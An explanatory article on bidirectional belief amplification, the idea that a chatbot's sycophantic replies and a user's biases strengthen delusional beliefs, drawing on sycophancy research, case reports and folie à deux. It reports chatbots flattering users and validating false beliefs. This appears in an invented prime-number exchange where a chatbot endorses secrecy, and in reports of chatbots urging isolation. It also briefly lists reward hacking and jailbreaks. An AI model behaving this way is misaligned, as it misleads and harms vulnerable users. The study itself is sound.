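# Bidirectional belief amplification between users and conversational AI

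## How a chatbot uses earlier messages, and what counts as a delusion

Bidirectional belief amplification is a process in which a user's expressed belief and a chatbot's replies strengthen each other over successive messages. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) proposed the term to explain how long conversations with chatbots such as ChatGPT might feed delusional ideas, especially in vulnerable people who use them for company or emotional support.

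In 2023 the psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard suggested that talking to chatbots might worsen delusions in people prone to psychosis, a state in which a person loses contact with reality. Since 2025 doctors, journalists and users have reported delusional spirals, which are long conversations in which confidence in an outlandish belief keeps rising. Two of Dohnány's co-authors saw similar patterns in patients with emerging psychosis or mania at British mental health clinics. Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine* described a King's College London review of 17 cases reported in the press, in which people often believed that they had glimpsed the true nature of reality, or that the chatbot was sentient or divine. CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up* included ChatGPT users' accounts of their own delusions.

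None of this establishes that chatbots cause psychosis. Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026), in *Characterizing the spiral*, reviewed the literature and found no reported case that demonstrates a causal link. A chatbot may have started the delusions or made them worse, or the person may already have been ill and simply worked the chatbot into their delusions. The known cases are those severe enough to reach a clinic or a newspaper, and nobody knows how many people use chatbots just as intensively without harm.

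### What goes into each reply

A chatbot runs on a language model, a large neural network that computes which words are likely to come next in a given text. It writes a reply piece by piece, and all the text so far affects which piece comes next. The text the model works from is called the context. Dohnány and colleagues describe it as containing the developer's standing instructions, the conversation so far, the newest message and, in some products, stored notes about the user.

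A conversation does not change the model's weights, the numbers set during training. The chatbot appears to remember earlier messages because the model receives the conversation again for each reply, including everything the user has claimed and everything the chatbot has written, at least until the conversation becomes too long to fit. Each message is labeled with who wrote it, but ordinarily nothing in the input shows whether anyone has checked the claims it contains.

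A single sentence from a user can change a chatbot's answer. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) asked five chatbots to analyze 15 famous poems, naming the wrong poet for each. All five could match the poems to the right poets, but they often accepted the user's mistake. One correctly identified John Donne as the author of "Song" but discussed the poem as Sylvia Plath's after the user attributed it to her. In another test, the user said a wrong answer was probably right, adding "but I'm really not sure", and accuracy fell by up to 27%. Developers have since replaced all five chatbots, so the rates are of historical interest, but a user's words still influence replies in the same way.

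A user can reveal a view gradually over several messages without ever stating it outright. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) allow for this by defining the model's effective input as the latest message together with the earlier ones that revealed the user's stance.

### An invented example

In an invented exchange, a man tells a chatbot, "I may have found a hidden pattern in the prime numbers. It seems to repeat every thirty numbers." (A prime is a whole number above 1 that is divisible only by 1 and itself.) The chatbot replies, "A hidden pattern that repeats every thirty numbers would be a remarkable find. How did you discover it?" The reply repeats "hidden pattern" and "every thirty numbers" from the man's message but leaves out "seems to". It also introduces the word "discover", in a question that presupposes he has made a discovery.

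In the third message, the man uses the word "discovered", which he got from the chatbot, writing, "I discovered it by writing the primes out in rows, and I can't find anyone who has noticed it before." The chatbot replies in the fourth message, "If no one has noticed it before, you may be the first, and your discovery could matter for encryption." He said only that he couldn't find anyone who had noticed it, but the reply starts from the premise that no one has. The chatbot also repeats his "discovered" as "your discovery" and adds the ideas that he may be the first and that the discovery could matter for encryption.

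In the fifth message the man writes, "So I have found something that could matter for encryption. Should I keep it secret?" In the sixth, the chatbot replies, "You have found a hidden pattern in the prime numbers, and keeping it secret for now is sensible." The chatbot takes "have found" and "secret" from the fifth message. It takes "a hidden pattern in the prime numbers" from the man's opening sentence, which is still in the context, but leaves out his "may".

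So "may have" has become "have" in six messages, and nobody has tested anything. Each reply, read alone, is polite and only slightly warmer than the message it answers. The man did notice a real pattern. Every prime above 5 leaves one of eight remainders when divided by 30 (1, 7, 11, 13, 17, 19, 23 or 29), because any other remainder would make the number a multiple of 2, 3 or 5. Mathematicians have long known this, and it only rules out numbers that cannot be prime. For example, 49 leaves a remainder of 19 but is not prime, because it is 7 times 7. Any of the three replies could have included this explanation.

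### Why replies lean toward agreement

Training partly explains why the replies drop the man's doubt and never get to the arithmetic. After a model has learned from a vast body of text, people compare pairs of its replies and mark the one they prefer. Developers use these choices to fit a reward model, a second program that scores any reply by how well raters would probably like it, and then adjust the chatbot to make high-scoring replies more likely. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. If raters tend to prefer replies that side with the user, the scores can reflect that preference and the adjustment can strengthen it. Shapira and colleagues derive when that happens. In an idealized version of the procedure, the trained model's probability of giving a reply is the old probability times e^(βr), rescaled so that all the probabilities sum to one, where r is the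 reply's score and β is the strength of the optimization. Suppose a model sides with a mistaken user 20% of the time and siding replies always score one point more than corrections. The share of siding replies rises to about 40% at β = 1 and about 65% at β = 2. When Shapira and colleagues ran public reward models on questions that contained a user's error, replies that agreed with the error had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. On the rest, corrections scored higher on average, and stronger selection by score made agreement with the error rarer.

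Such a lean produces sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interest. It is less clear how much of it comes from human ratings. Sharma and colleagues analyzed 15,000 comparisons and found that matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which reply a rater preferred. But no single feature shifted the probability of winning by more than about 6%, truthfulness also helped a reply to win, and the model they followed through training was already somewhat sycophantic before the reinforcement stage began. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, count agreement as sycophantic only where the user's claim called for correction or resistance. In three collections of ratings, they found that the preferred reply was more often the more validating one, by margins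 of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and that this preference for validation was often strongest where agreement was appropriate. They also trace some inappropriate agreement to AI judges whose grading instructions reward qualities like supportiveness, and to user profiles in the context. Ratings can still make a product sycophantic when developers weight them badly. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days because it flattered users, validated their doubts and fueled their anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the change partly to a new reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which, along with other changes, weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

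### Mistake, odd idea, story, delusion

By the sixth message the man is wrong about the importance of his pattern, and a chatbot has told him he is right, but that does not make him deluded. A delusion is a firmly held false or highly implausible belief that persists despite contrary evidence. *Recent Work on the Nature and Development of Delusions* quotes the fuller definition in DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual. It adds that the belief rests on a faulty inference about the outside world and that other members of the person's culture do not ordinarily accept it. This last condition excludes articles of religious faith.

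Whether a belief is fixed matters more to the definition of a delusion than whether it is false. Another passage of the manual, reproduced on the mental health practice website Improving MI Practices, mentions only "fixed beliefs" that do not change in light of conflicting evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a reason for leaving falsity out, which is that a person can have the delusion that a spouse is unfaithful and the spouse may be unfaithful. Fixity also separates a delusion from an ordinary mistake. If a friend shows the man the eight remainders and he laughs and drops the matter, he made a mistake, however excited he had been. A chatbot that only agrees never tests a belief in this way. The six messages cannot show whether the man would drop his belief, because no one in them offers him any contrary evidence.

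Strongly held odd ideas are harder to classify. Psychiatry calls some of them overvalued ideas, a term that *Pathological fixation on shared beliefs* traces to Carl Wernicke in the late nineteenth century. Sources disagree on what separates them from delusions. In *Understanding delusions*, Kiran and Chaudhury (2009) use conviction as the test, since a person with an overvalued idea keeps at least some doubt. *Extreme Overvalued Beliefs* says an overvalued idea can be as rigid as a delusion, but others in the person's culture or subculture share it. The 2026 review *Overvalued Ideas* is closer to the first view and describes a belief held less intensely than a delusion, but it also finds that researchers and clinicians define the term inconsistently.

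The two criteria give different results for the man. Judged by conviction, he starts far from delusion, with "may have" and "seems to" in his first two sentences, and is somewhat nearer by the fifth message. Judged by whether others share the belief, his case looks more like delusion because no one does. The chatbot repeats his idea back to him, but the two of them don't form a subculture because, as Augustin and colleagues put it, chatbots hold no beliefs of their own.

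Fiction and role-play don't require the user or the chatbot to believe what is said. A novelist could produce the same six messages with a chatbot while drafting a character who thinks he has made a major discovery about prime numbers. But one party can be in a story while the other is not. Dohnány and colleagues use "role-play" for a model's ability to adapt its replies to the context by taking on various characters and styles. When they write of a chatbot's "belief" or "delusion", they mean only that it can play an agent who has one. The polite assistant at the start of every chat is also a character the model plays. Augustin and colleagues, drawing on earlier work on role-play, note that a user can unintentionally coax a model out of that character and into a very different one. The man may then take a reply as a mathematician's verdict when the model is only continuing a story, set up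 by his own messages, about a discovery.

These cases can look identical from the outside. Most reported cases of AI-associated delusions include no structured psychiatric assessment, according to Augustin and colleagues, and some may involve delusion-like beliefs that fall below the threshold for a diagnosis. Researchers who work from chat logs have even less information than a clinician examining a patient, so in their studies "delusional" describes only what a message says. The message "I have found a hidden pattern in the prime numbers" could be labeled delusional whether a patient or a novelist wrote it.

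## What bidirectional belief amplification means

The man with the prime numbers adopted the word "discovered" from his chatbot's replies, and the chatbot adopted "hidden pattern" and "secret" from him. This kind of two-way influence is central to the account that Dohnány and colleagues posted as a preprint in July 2025 and published in revised form in *Nature Mental Health* in March 2026. Dohnány and colleagues argue that neither the flaws of chatbots nor the biases of users explain the reported harm alone, and that the danger comes from how the two combine.

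### What each side brings

Dohnány and colleagues list eight things to watch for in chatbots and four human biases.

| Side | Tendency | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | Sycophancy | Agreeing with the views a user expresses and validating them |
| Chatbot | Role-play | Adapting character and style to the conversation so far |
| Chatbot | Anthropomimesis | Human-like features that developers design into a system |
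| Chatbot | Companionship-reinforcing behavior | Anything that makes an emotional bond more likely, including sycophancy, human-like features, replies that deepen a user's isolation, and attempts to keep the conversation going after answering the original question |
| Chatbot | Hallucination | False statements in fluent, confident language |
| Chatbot | Overcorrection | Doubting or dropping a first answer too readily when a user objects |
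| Chatbot | Reward hacking and proxy failure | Scoring well on the measure used in training while missing what the developers wanted |
| Chatbot | Jailbreak | Prohibited output in response to text unlike anything in the safety training |
| Human | Confirmation bias | Giving extra weight to information that fits existing beliefs |
| Human | Motivated reasoning | Reasoning toward a conclusion that is comforting or welcome |
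| Human | Homophily | Preferring the company of similar people |
| Human | Anthropomorphism | Attributing intentions, feelings or consciousness to something that isn't human |

The human biases affect both training and use. During training, raters may reward replies that agree with them, which makes the chatbot more sycophantic. Users may then enjoy those replies and come back for more. The comparisons that Sharma and colleagues analyzed fit a weaker version of this account, since the raters' preference for agreement was real but modest.

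Within a conversation, the loop runs through the context. Suppose the man reads that his pattern "would be a remarkable find". Confirmation bias leads him to notice "remarkable" more than "would", and because he would like to have found something, he doesn't look hard for reasons to doubt it. The sentence is fluent and confident, so he may take it as the opinion of a knowledgeable outsider. His next message expresses less doubt. That message joins the context, and the model bases its next reply on a conversation in which he sounds surer than before. Dohnány and colleagues call the result a "single-person echo chamber". The user keeps encountering his own interpretations in a distorted and stronger form, and they seem to come from somewhere else.

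The loop can strengthen two beliefs at once, one about the primes and one about the chatbot, such as that it understands him. Dohnány and colleagues think the belief about the chatbot plays a large role, because people who trust a chatbot as a companion may find it harder to notice when they should doubt a reply. They acknowledge that direct evidence for this is limited. In one study they cite, seeing a chatbot as intelligent predicted changes in people's beliefs on a general knowledge task better than seeing it as conscious did.

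Overcorrection fits the account less well than the other entries in the table. If the man had written "This is probably nothing" in his third message, a chatbot that gives in too easily might well have agreed. A chatbot's agreement could therefore weaken a belief as well as strengthen it, depending on which way the user leans, so the account applies mainly to users who already lean toward the belief or stop doubting it early.

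Dohnány and colleagues expect the loop to affect the general population subtly and some people much more strongly. People with psychosis tend to form confident beliefs on little evidence. People with social anxiety may prefer a companion that never rejects them, and then see less of the friends who would have questioned an odd idea. Dohnány and colleagues call many parts of their proposal speculative and say they don't know how common the loop is. Their test was a simulation in which copies of one language model played both the users and the chatbots.

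Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues (2026) use the same term in *An Echo Chamber of One*. They contrast chatbots with social media, where they see a largely one-way relationship between a user and a feed. Feeds also adapt to what people click on, so the difference is one of degree. Augustin and colleagues describe a spectrum in which a static website shows everyone the same page, a social media algorithm selects posts for each user, and a chatbot writes new text in response to each message. A feed could show the man other people's posts about primes, but they wouldn't be about the pattern he described thirty seconds ago.

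### Four pathways

*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) splits the loop into four pathways to estimate each one from the chat logs of 19 people who had shown delusional thinking. One pathway, reinforcement, is the influence of the chatbot's messages on the user's later ones, as when the man adopted the word "discovered". Another, mirroring, is the influence of the user's messages on the chatbot's later ones, as when the replies repeated "hidden pattern".

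In the other two pathways, each party influences itself. Entrenchment is the influence of the user's earlier messages on their later ones. Someone who has written "I discovered it" may find it awkward to go back to "I may have noticed something". Self-consistency is the influence of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones. Its earlier replies are part of the context, so if one reply calls the pattern a discovery, later replies are more likely to do the same.

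Mehta and colleagues treat sycophancy, which gets most of the blame in public discussion, as a combination of reinforcement and mirroring. Entrenchment and self-consistency can sustain a belief in either party's messages without further encouragement from the other. Stopping a chatbot from agreeing with the user's newest message might therefore not end a spiral, because the chatbot could still be continuing a story from its own replies an hour earlier.

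The pathways are hard to tell apart in a short exchange. In the fourth message of the invented example, the chatbot mentions "your discovery". The word may come from the man's previous message, which would be mirroring, or from the chatbot's earlier question "How did you discover it?", which would be self-consistency. Both messages are in the context, and six messages are too few to tell which. With thousands of messages, researchers can estimate how much a delusional message from each party raises the chance of another one later.

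Each pathway has a strength and a duration, so a message may have a large effect that is gone by the next turn or a small effect that lasts. Mehta and colleagues point out that effects add up when one delusional message still has an influence as the next arrives, and that a conversation tends to calm down when the influence fades faster than new delusional messages come in.

Stacking has a limit, though. Suppose each turn brings a new message with a push of 1, and half of the remaining push fades between turns. The total is 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on, which never passes 2. If only a tenth fades each turn, the limit is 10. The total can rise past the limit only if the messages become stronger or more frequent, which a feedback loop can cause.

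### Nothing in the account requires a chatbot to mean it

The loop requires that the user's messages affect the replies and that the user can read the replies as agreement. Both can happen even if the system has no views on the subject and no wish to mislead anyone. Audio feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker likewise requires no intent. Augustin and colleagues accordingly describe chatbot behavior as "functional output patterns".

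For the account to hold, the user, unlike the chatbot, must believe something and grow more sure of it during the conversation. The user's messages are only indirect evidence of that. A user who is unsure may write boldly to see how the chatbot responds, and one who is certain may write "maybe" out of politeness. The definition refers to the user's expressed belief because that is what a chatbot can respond to and a researcher can read.

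### Five premises

Dohnány and colleagues' account can be stated as five premises, though they don't present it that way. Any of the premises could be false while others were true.

1. The chatbot takes up the user's belief and extends it.
2. The chatbot's agreement raises the user's confidence.
3. These two influences feed each other in real conversations.
4. Their combined effect grows, or at least fails to fade, over long conversations and across sessions.
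5. Nothing outside the loop corrects the belief.

Even if experiments confirmed that chatbots extend beliefs and that agreement raises confidence, there might still be no loop in ordinary use. Chatbots might agree most with people who were already certain and have little confidence left to gain, or people who feel vindicated might mostly end the conversation. The premise about real conversations therefore needs its own evidence.

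A loop could also exist and do little harm. If its effect faded within a few messages, the man would think a little too highly of himself for an evening. The premise that the effect grows or persists is what makes the loop a possible psychiatric concern.

Outside correction matters because a belief that yields to it is not a delusion, however sure the chatbot has made the user. But the loop can affect how much correction the user gets. Dohnány and colleagues worry that chatbots may replace the human contact through which people test their beliefs. A user who has stopped seeing friends no longer hears their corrections, and talking to the chatbot may be part of the reason the user stopped seeing them.

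### Influence, persistence and escalation

"Strengthen each other" could describe several different situations. Mutual influence means only that each party's messages affect the other's. Persistence means that a belief fades slowly or not at all, and escalation means that it keeps getting stronger. A small illustrative model with invented numbers helps to separate them.

Let u be the strength of belief that the user expresses and c the strength that the chatbot expresses. One step covers a message from each of them, and the strengths change as follows:

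next u = a·u + b·c

next c = d·c + e·u

The letter a represents entrenchment, the share of the user's expressed belief that carries over to the next step without the AI's influence. Reinforcement is b, self-consistency is d, and mirroring is e. For now, a and d are both below 1, so either party's expressed belief would fade without the other's influence.

After the first few steps, both strengths change by the same factor at every step. Call it g. Then g·u = a·u + b·c and g·c = d·c + e·u, which can be rearranged as (g − a)·u = b·c and (g − d)·c = e·u. Multiplying these two equations together cancels u and c and leaves:

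(g − a)(g − d) = b·e

When the belief holds steady, g is 1 and b·e equals (1 − a)(1 − d). The belief grows only if b·e is larger than that. The terms 1 − a and 1 − d are the shares of the belief that each party would lose per step without the other's influence, and b·e is the strength of the influence that passes from the user to the chatbot and back.

If a = 0.6, d = 0.5 and e = 0.8, the losses multiply to 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so b has to be above 0.25 for the belief to escalate. The table shows four values of b, with the user starting at a belief strength of 1 and the chatbot at 0.

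| Reinforcement (b) | Long-run change per step | User's expressed belief after 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Falls 40% | Almost 0 |
| 0.2 | Falls about 5% | 0.22 |
| 0.25 | Level | 0.56 |
| 0.3 | Grows about 4% | 1.26 |

At b = 0 the chatbot mirrors the user but has no effect on him, and his belief halves in less than two steps. At b = 0.2 the influence is mutual, and the belief still fades rather than escalating, but it takes about 14 steps to halve. The slower fading could matter a good deal to a real person, who might act on a belief that would otherwise have been gone in minutes. Evidence that chatbots and users influence each other is therefore not enough to show that beliefs escalate, and chatbots could still do harm even if they don't.

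Escalation can also be easy to miss. At b = 0.3 the user's expressed belief first drops to 0.6, because the chatbot starts at 0 and doesn't yet reinforce it. The belief is still only 0.83 after ten steps and doesn't pass its starting level until the fifteenth. An experiment that stopped after ten steps would find the user less convinced than at the beginning.

If the user's belief doesn't fade at all on its own, a is 1 and the threshold falls to zero. Any mutual influence, however weak, then leads to escalation. Someone who already has a fixed delusion may be closer to this case, although the model's simplicity probably exaggerates the danger here.

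The model sets no upper limit on belief strength, so a belief that starts growing never stops. Real users can't be more than certain, and with a limit, growth would level off and the belief would persist at a high level instead of escalating. The four parameters also stay constant, whereas a user's trust may build up over weeks and a chatbot's replies may become more cautious once the user mentions not sleeping. Only the belief's strength changes in the model, but in reported cases the story also gains new content, as the prime pattern gained a connection to encryption. The model also leaves out friends, doctors and bad nights, so it assumes that nothing outside the loop worsens or corrects the belief.

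A smaller simplification is that both parties change at the same moment, although a real chatbot responds to the newest message. Letting the chatbot respond to the user's new value changes the speed of growth but not the threshold. The estimates that Mehta and colleagues derived from chat logs can't simply replace the invented numbers, because they describe changes in the odds that a message endorses a delusion, and each pathway in their statistical model fades at its own rate.

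### Four hard cases

A person entering a manic episode may grow more certain every day, no matter who they talk to. In the model this is a user with a above 1. Suppose a is 1.02, b is 0, and d and e are as before. The chatbot then has no influence on the user, whose expressed belief grows 2% a step. Because the chatbot mirrors the user, its expressed belief soon grows at the same rate and stays at about one and a half times the user's. By the definition this isn't a loop, since the influence runs only from the user to the chatbot. Someone reading the transcript could easily mistake it for one, because both beliefs climb together with the chatbot's ahead.

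Several published cases have possible causes other than the chatbot. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) describes a 26-year-old woman whose psychosis centered on digitally resurrecting a dead sibling through a chatbot. Before the psychosis began, she had gone 36 hours short of sleep and started taking stimulants again. According to Augustin and colleagues, she relapsed when she returned to the chatbot after stopping antipsychotic medication, so the relapse also has two possible causes. *Lost in Delusion* also describes a 41-year-old man with AI-themed delusions who was taking anabolic or hormone supplements, barely sleeping and had a history of drug-induced psychosis. Au Yeung and colleagues warn that in such cases the chatbot may have supplied the content of a delusion without causing it.

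A middle possibility, which *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* considers equally plausible, is that a vulnerable person turns to a chatbot more heavily because of that vulnerability, and the heavy use then makes the condition worse. This counts as bidirectional amplification if the chatbot strengthened the belief beyond what would have happened anyway, even if it didn't start the belief and wasn't necessary for its growth. Different parts of a case can also have different causes. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* reports on a man who used a chatbot to make sense of a psychedelic experience. The chatbot recast the experience as part of a spiritual awakening, and that idea made up much of his delusional system. The drug may explain his mania, while the chatbot explains part of the story he told about it.

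The Harvard Gazette's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026) describes a typology by John Torous, Matthew Flathers and Spencer Roux that sorts cases by the chatbot's role in a patient's delusions. A chatbot can be a catalyst for new symptoms, an amplifier of existing ones, a co-author of the harmful narrative, or the object of the delusion. A person could have a delusion about a chatbot without ever using one, so the object role doesn't imply that the chatbot's replies influenced the delusion. The amplifier and co-author roles come closest to bidirectional amplification, but assigning a case to either requires judging what the replies changed.

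A chatbot that only echoes the user can still amplify a belief if the echo influences the user enough. In the model, a chatbot that always returns the user's last belief strength exactly has d = 0 and e = 1, and the belief escalates if a + b is greater than 1. If a is 0.6, the user would have to give his own returned words a weight above 0.4, which is possible if he takes them for a second opinion. Mehta and colleagues compare their two-way model with a one-way alternative in which chatbots repeat a user's delusions but have no effect on them, so nothing is amplified.

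A chatbot can also mislead a user without saying anything false. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulates a user who updates beliefs exactly as probability theory prescribes. Even a chatbot limited to true statements could send this user into a delusional spiral by presenting only the facts that confirmed the belief. The loop therefore does not require the chatbot to "extend" the user's belief. Selecting confirming facts or repeating the belief can be enough if the user becomes more confident as a result.

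A chatbot may also introduce the belief itself, for example through a hallucination, although the usual description starts with a user who brings an odd idea and a chatbot that validates it. In the prime-number exchange, the man brought the pattern and the chatbot linked it to encryption. When he asked whether to keep the pattern secret, he was repeating the chatbot's idea back to it in his own words. In the model, if the user starts at 0 and the chatbot at 1, with b at 0.3, growth settles at the same rate of about 4% per step. If the man had believed the claim about encryption and never mentioned it again, he would have been misinformed, but the influence would have gone only one way. In a long conversation, the user may introduce some claims and the chatbot others, so it makes more sense to ask who introduced each claim than who introduced the delusion.

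The last case is a story that the user knows is fiction and the conversation treats as fiction. A novelist and a chatbot could make a character more certain with every message, and u and c would rise as they do in a real spiral, because they measure only what each party expresses. "Belief" in the definition therefore has to mean belief that the user sincerely expresses. Mehta and colleagues similarly exclude figurative, hypothetical, narrative and joking statements from their count of delusional messages. The account does not require the chatbot to be sincere.

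Users can cross that line without saying so. Some of the conversations that Mehta and colleagues studied appeared to begin as role-play or fiction and gradually develop into real delusional belief. By the definition, those conversations became bidirectional amplification partway through, possibly without a single message marking the change. The change might be easier to see outside the conversation, for instance in whether the man tells a friend that he is working on a story or that he has made a discovery.

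## The comparison with folie à deux

Dohnány and colleagues named their paper after folie à deux (French for "madness of two"), the psychiatric term for a delusion that two closely connected people share and reinforce in each other. Dohnány and colleagues apply the term only to the extreme end of the loop between user and chatbot. Psychiatrists have changed their minds about folie à deux since the nineteenth century, and their later doubts are at least as relevant to chatbots as the original description.

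### The psychiatric history

Charles Lasègue and Jules Falret introduced the concept of folie à deux in France in 1877, though *Crime and Folie À Deux*, a review from the 1950s, mentions a case that William Harvey noted in 1651. Lasègue and Falret described an active partner, the more intelligent and authoritative of the two, who created the delusion and imposed it on a passive one. They thought the passive partner was not truly psychotic but "absurdly credulous". Psychiatrists now usually call the partners the primary and the secondary. *The nosological significance of Folie à Deux* (Arnone, Patel and Tan, 2006) lists the original criteria, which describe a syndrome of women living "more or less confined". It also mentions that secondaries elaborate on the delusions they take over, so the passive partner contributes to the delusion too.

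In 1942 Alexander Gralnick reviewed 103 cases and the English-language literature, and distinguished four subtypes of folie à deux using older European concepts. In *folie imposée*, a healthy person adopts a deluded person's belief and tends to give it up once the two are separated. In *folie communiquée*, the second person resists for a while, then adopts the delusion and keeps it even after separation. In *folie simultanée*, two predisposed people develop the same delusions at the same time. In *folie induite*, someone already deluded adds new delusions from another patient. The subtypes differ mainly in how ill the second person already was, which is also the main point of dispute about chatbot users.

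Diagnostic manuals later simplified this. The World Health Organization's ICD-10 listed "induced delusional disorder", and DSM-IV, the 1994 edition of the American manual, listed "shared psychotic disorder". DSM-IV required a close relationship with someone who already had an established delusion, a similar delusion in the patient, and no better explanation such as another psychotic illness or a drug. According to *Folie À Trois*, a report on a patient who shared delusions with her sister and a fellow patient, DSM-5 removed the separate diagnosis and kept only an entry for "delusional symptoms in the partner of an individual with delusional disorder", under other specified psychotic disorders. A chatbot user fits neither the DSM-IV nor the DSM-5 wording, because both require the partner to be a person with a delusion.

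Case reviews undermine the assumption that the secondary starts out healthy. Arnone and colleagues found 64 cases published between 1993 and 2005 and analyzed the 42 that met their criteria, alongside an earlier review of 61 cases from 1942 to 1993. Of the 42 secondaries, 12 had another psychiatric diagnosis, which was schizophrenia in six cases. The earlier review recorded a further diagnosis in 89% of secondaries. Arnone and colleagues suggest that closeness to the primary may only trigger an illness the secondary would have developed anyway.

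Case reports can't establish that either, because doctors are more likely to publish unusual cases and neither review includes relatives who lived with a deluded person for years and stayed well. The chatbot literature also leaves out comparable users who stayed well.

### Closeness, isolation and separation

In 41 of the 42 newer pairs, both people belonged to the same family, and just over half were couples. A chatbot user has no shared past with the chatbot but can quickly build up a lot of contact. Augustin and colleagues cite a press report of a 47-year-old man with no previous mental illness who spent over 300 hours talking to a chatbot. Dohnány and colleagues cite research in which the heaviest ChatGPT users were more likely to regard it as a friend. So the comparison holds for the user's side of the relationship, but the chatbot has no attachment to the user, although its replies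 may read as if it did.

The two situations look most alike in the social isolation of the people affected. Arnone and colleagues found isolation reported in 64% of the newer cases, compared with 84% in the earlier review. Dohnány and colleagues cite two studies, from OpenAI and MIT, that linked heavy chatbot use to greater loneliness and isolation, mostly because of the most isolated participants. These are associations, and lonely people may simply use chatbots more. In some reported cases, a chatbot allegedly advised the user to see less of friends and family, which would mean it contributed to the isolation.

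A chatbot may provide less of an independent check on a user's belief than a human partner would. A woman who shares her sister's fear of being watched can still look out of the window and see that the street is empty. A chatbot usually has no information about the street except what the user types.

The traditional treatment is to separate the pair. If the secondary is merely credulous, the belief should fade once the primary is gone. Arnone and colleagues report that doctors used separation alone for 8 of the 42 secondaries, separation with medication for 13, and medication alone for 26. These numbers add up to more than 42, so the categories must overlap. They conclude from this that separation is often insufficient, but the figures count treatments rather than recoveries, and a doctor may prescribe an antipsychotic without first waiting to see whether separation works. An earlier case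 report by the same group gives more direct support, since the symptoms did not disappear when the pair separated. Kumar, Subramanyam and colleagues (2005), in *Folie à deux*, write that most patients need several treatments, including antipsychotics and family therapy. None of these sources gives a recovery rate for separation alone.

The older literature suggests that stopping chatbot use might be enough for a user whose case resembles *folie imposée*, but probably not for one with an illness of their own. It gives no way to tell the two apart beforehand.

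### Where the comparison fails

In classical folie à deux, the primary has an established delusion before the secondary adopts it. A chatbot has no such delusion, and a new conversation contains no theory until the user or a reply introduces one. Augustin and colleagues therefore regard folie à deux as a metaphor. They think the delusion forms gradually in the conversation rather than passing fully formed from one side to the other.

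Overcorrection also makes chatbots unconvincing primaries, since someone with a fixed delusion holds on to it when challenged. A chatbot gives way easily, like Lasègue and Falret's credulous secondary. But if the chatbot is the secondary, the user is the primary, and the classical account was mainly about how the secondary becomes deluded. It explains little about how someone else's agreement changes a primary's delusion, which is the part of the loop that matters most for a chatbot user who already has an odd idea. The name "folie à deux" supports the loop less than it seems to, because a delusion passing from one person to another doesn't show that the second person's agreement strengthens it in the first.

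A third mismatch is that the user can restart the chatbot, whereas neither person in a folie à deux can erase the other's memory. Unless the product stores notes about earlier conversations, a new one contains none of the story, and the user has to bring it back.

Roles are less of a problem for the comparison. In the invented exchange, the man and the chatbot were each the primary for one claim, and human partners can switch roles too. Two of the case reports that Arnone and colleagues included concern a reversal of roles, one between a mother and daughter after immigration. A chatbot can switch much faster, adopting the user's claim and adding its own in a single reply.

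### Rival descriptions

Journalists have used the terms "AI psychosis" and "ChatGPT psychosis", which suggest a diagnosis that doesn't exist. Augustin and colleagues prefer "AI-associated delusions" and call the process an "amplification spiral". They propose that three chatbot tendencies combine to produce it: copying the user's wording and sentence structure, building new content from the user's ideas and history, and sycophancy. They consider this compatible with bidirectional belief amplification. Other writers disagree more substantially about what is going wrong, and their accounts lead to different expectations.

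*Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or "AI Psychosis"* (Hudon and Stip, 2025) describes a "digital folie à deux" in which the chatbot is a passive partner that reinforces the user's delusions. Hudon and Stip start from the stress-vulnerability model, an established theory that psychosis develops when a predisposed person is under more stress than they can cope with. Chatbot use can add to that stress, for example by reducing sleep, and can also reduce contact with people who would disagree with the user. Some people with psychosis also read too much intention into others' behavior, and may do the same with a chatbot. Hudon and Stip make no causal claims, but suggest testing how exposure (hours of use, night-time use and emotional intensity) interacts with vulnerability (trauma history, poor sleep and schizotypy, a tendency toward unusual beliefs and perceptions).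 If they are right, the same number of hours should do much more harm to vulnerable users than to others. The word "passive" also implies that the story comes mainly from the user. Researchers can test that with chat logs, and the encryption claim in the invented exchange illustrates a counterexample.

Dohnány and colleagues' "single-person echo chamber" puts more weight on the user's existing views. It implies that two people who bring opposite suspicions to the same chatbot should each leave more convinced of their own. It explains less well why reported cases are similar. Augustin and colleagues cite a review of 20 press cases with recurring themes of spiritual awakening, AI sentience and romantic attachment, and a pure echo wouldn't push different users toward the same themes. But the similarity may come from the users, since grandiose and romantic delusions are much older than chatbots,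 or from journalists' choice of cases.

The philosopher Lucy Osler treats delusion as something that can be distributed across a person and a tool, much as a man who relies on a notebook for his appointments does part of his remembering with the notebook. Part of a delusion might consist of transcripts, generated documents and the replies the user expects when a doubt comes up. On this view, a user who lost access to the chatbot should still be able to state the belief but have trouble reproducing its details and defenses, and a clinician who interviewed only the patient would miss part of the delusion. If the belief survived intact without the chatbot, it would be simpler to say that the delusion belonged to the person and the chatbot helped cause it.

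Brosnahan and Lipińska (2026), in *Speaking to No One*, think the trouble starts with the user's relationship with the chatbot, not with any particular belief. They draw on the double bind, an idea Gregory Bateson and colleagues proposed in 1956. A person in a double bind receives two messages that they cannot both obey, and suffers if they leave or point out the contradiction. Their example is a parent who asks a child for a hug while emotionally pulling away. A chatbot's replies sound as though someone understands the user, but if asked, it denies understanding anything. A user who treats it as a tool loses a relationship that has come to matter, but treating it as a person contradicts its denial.

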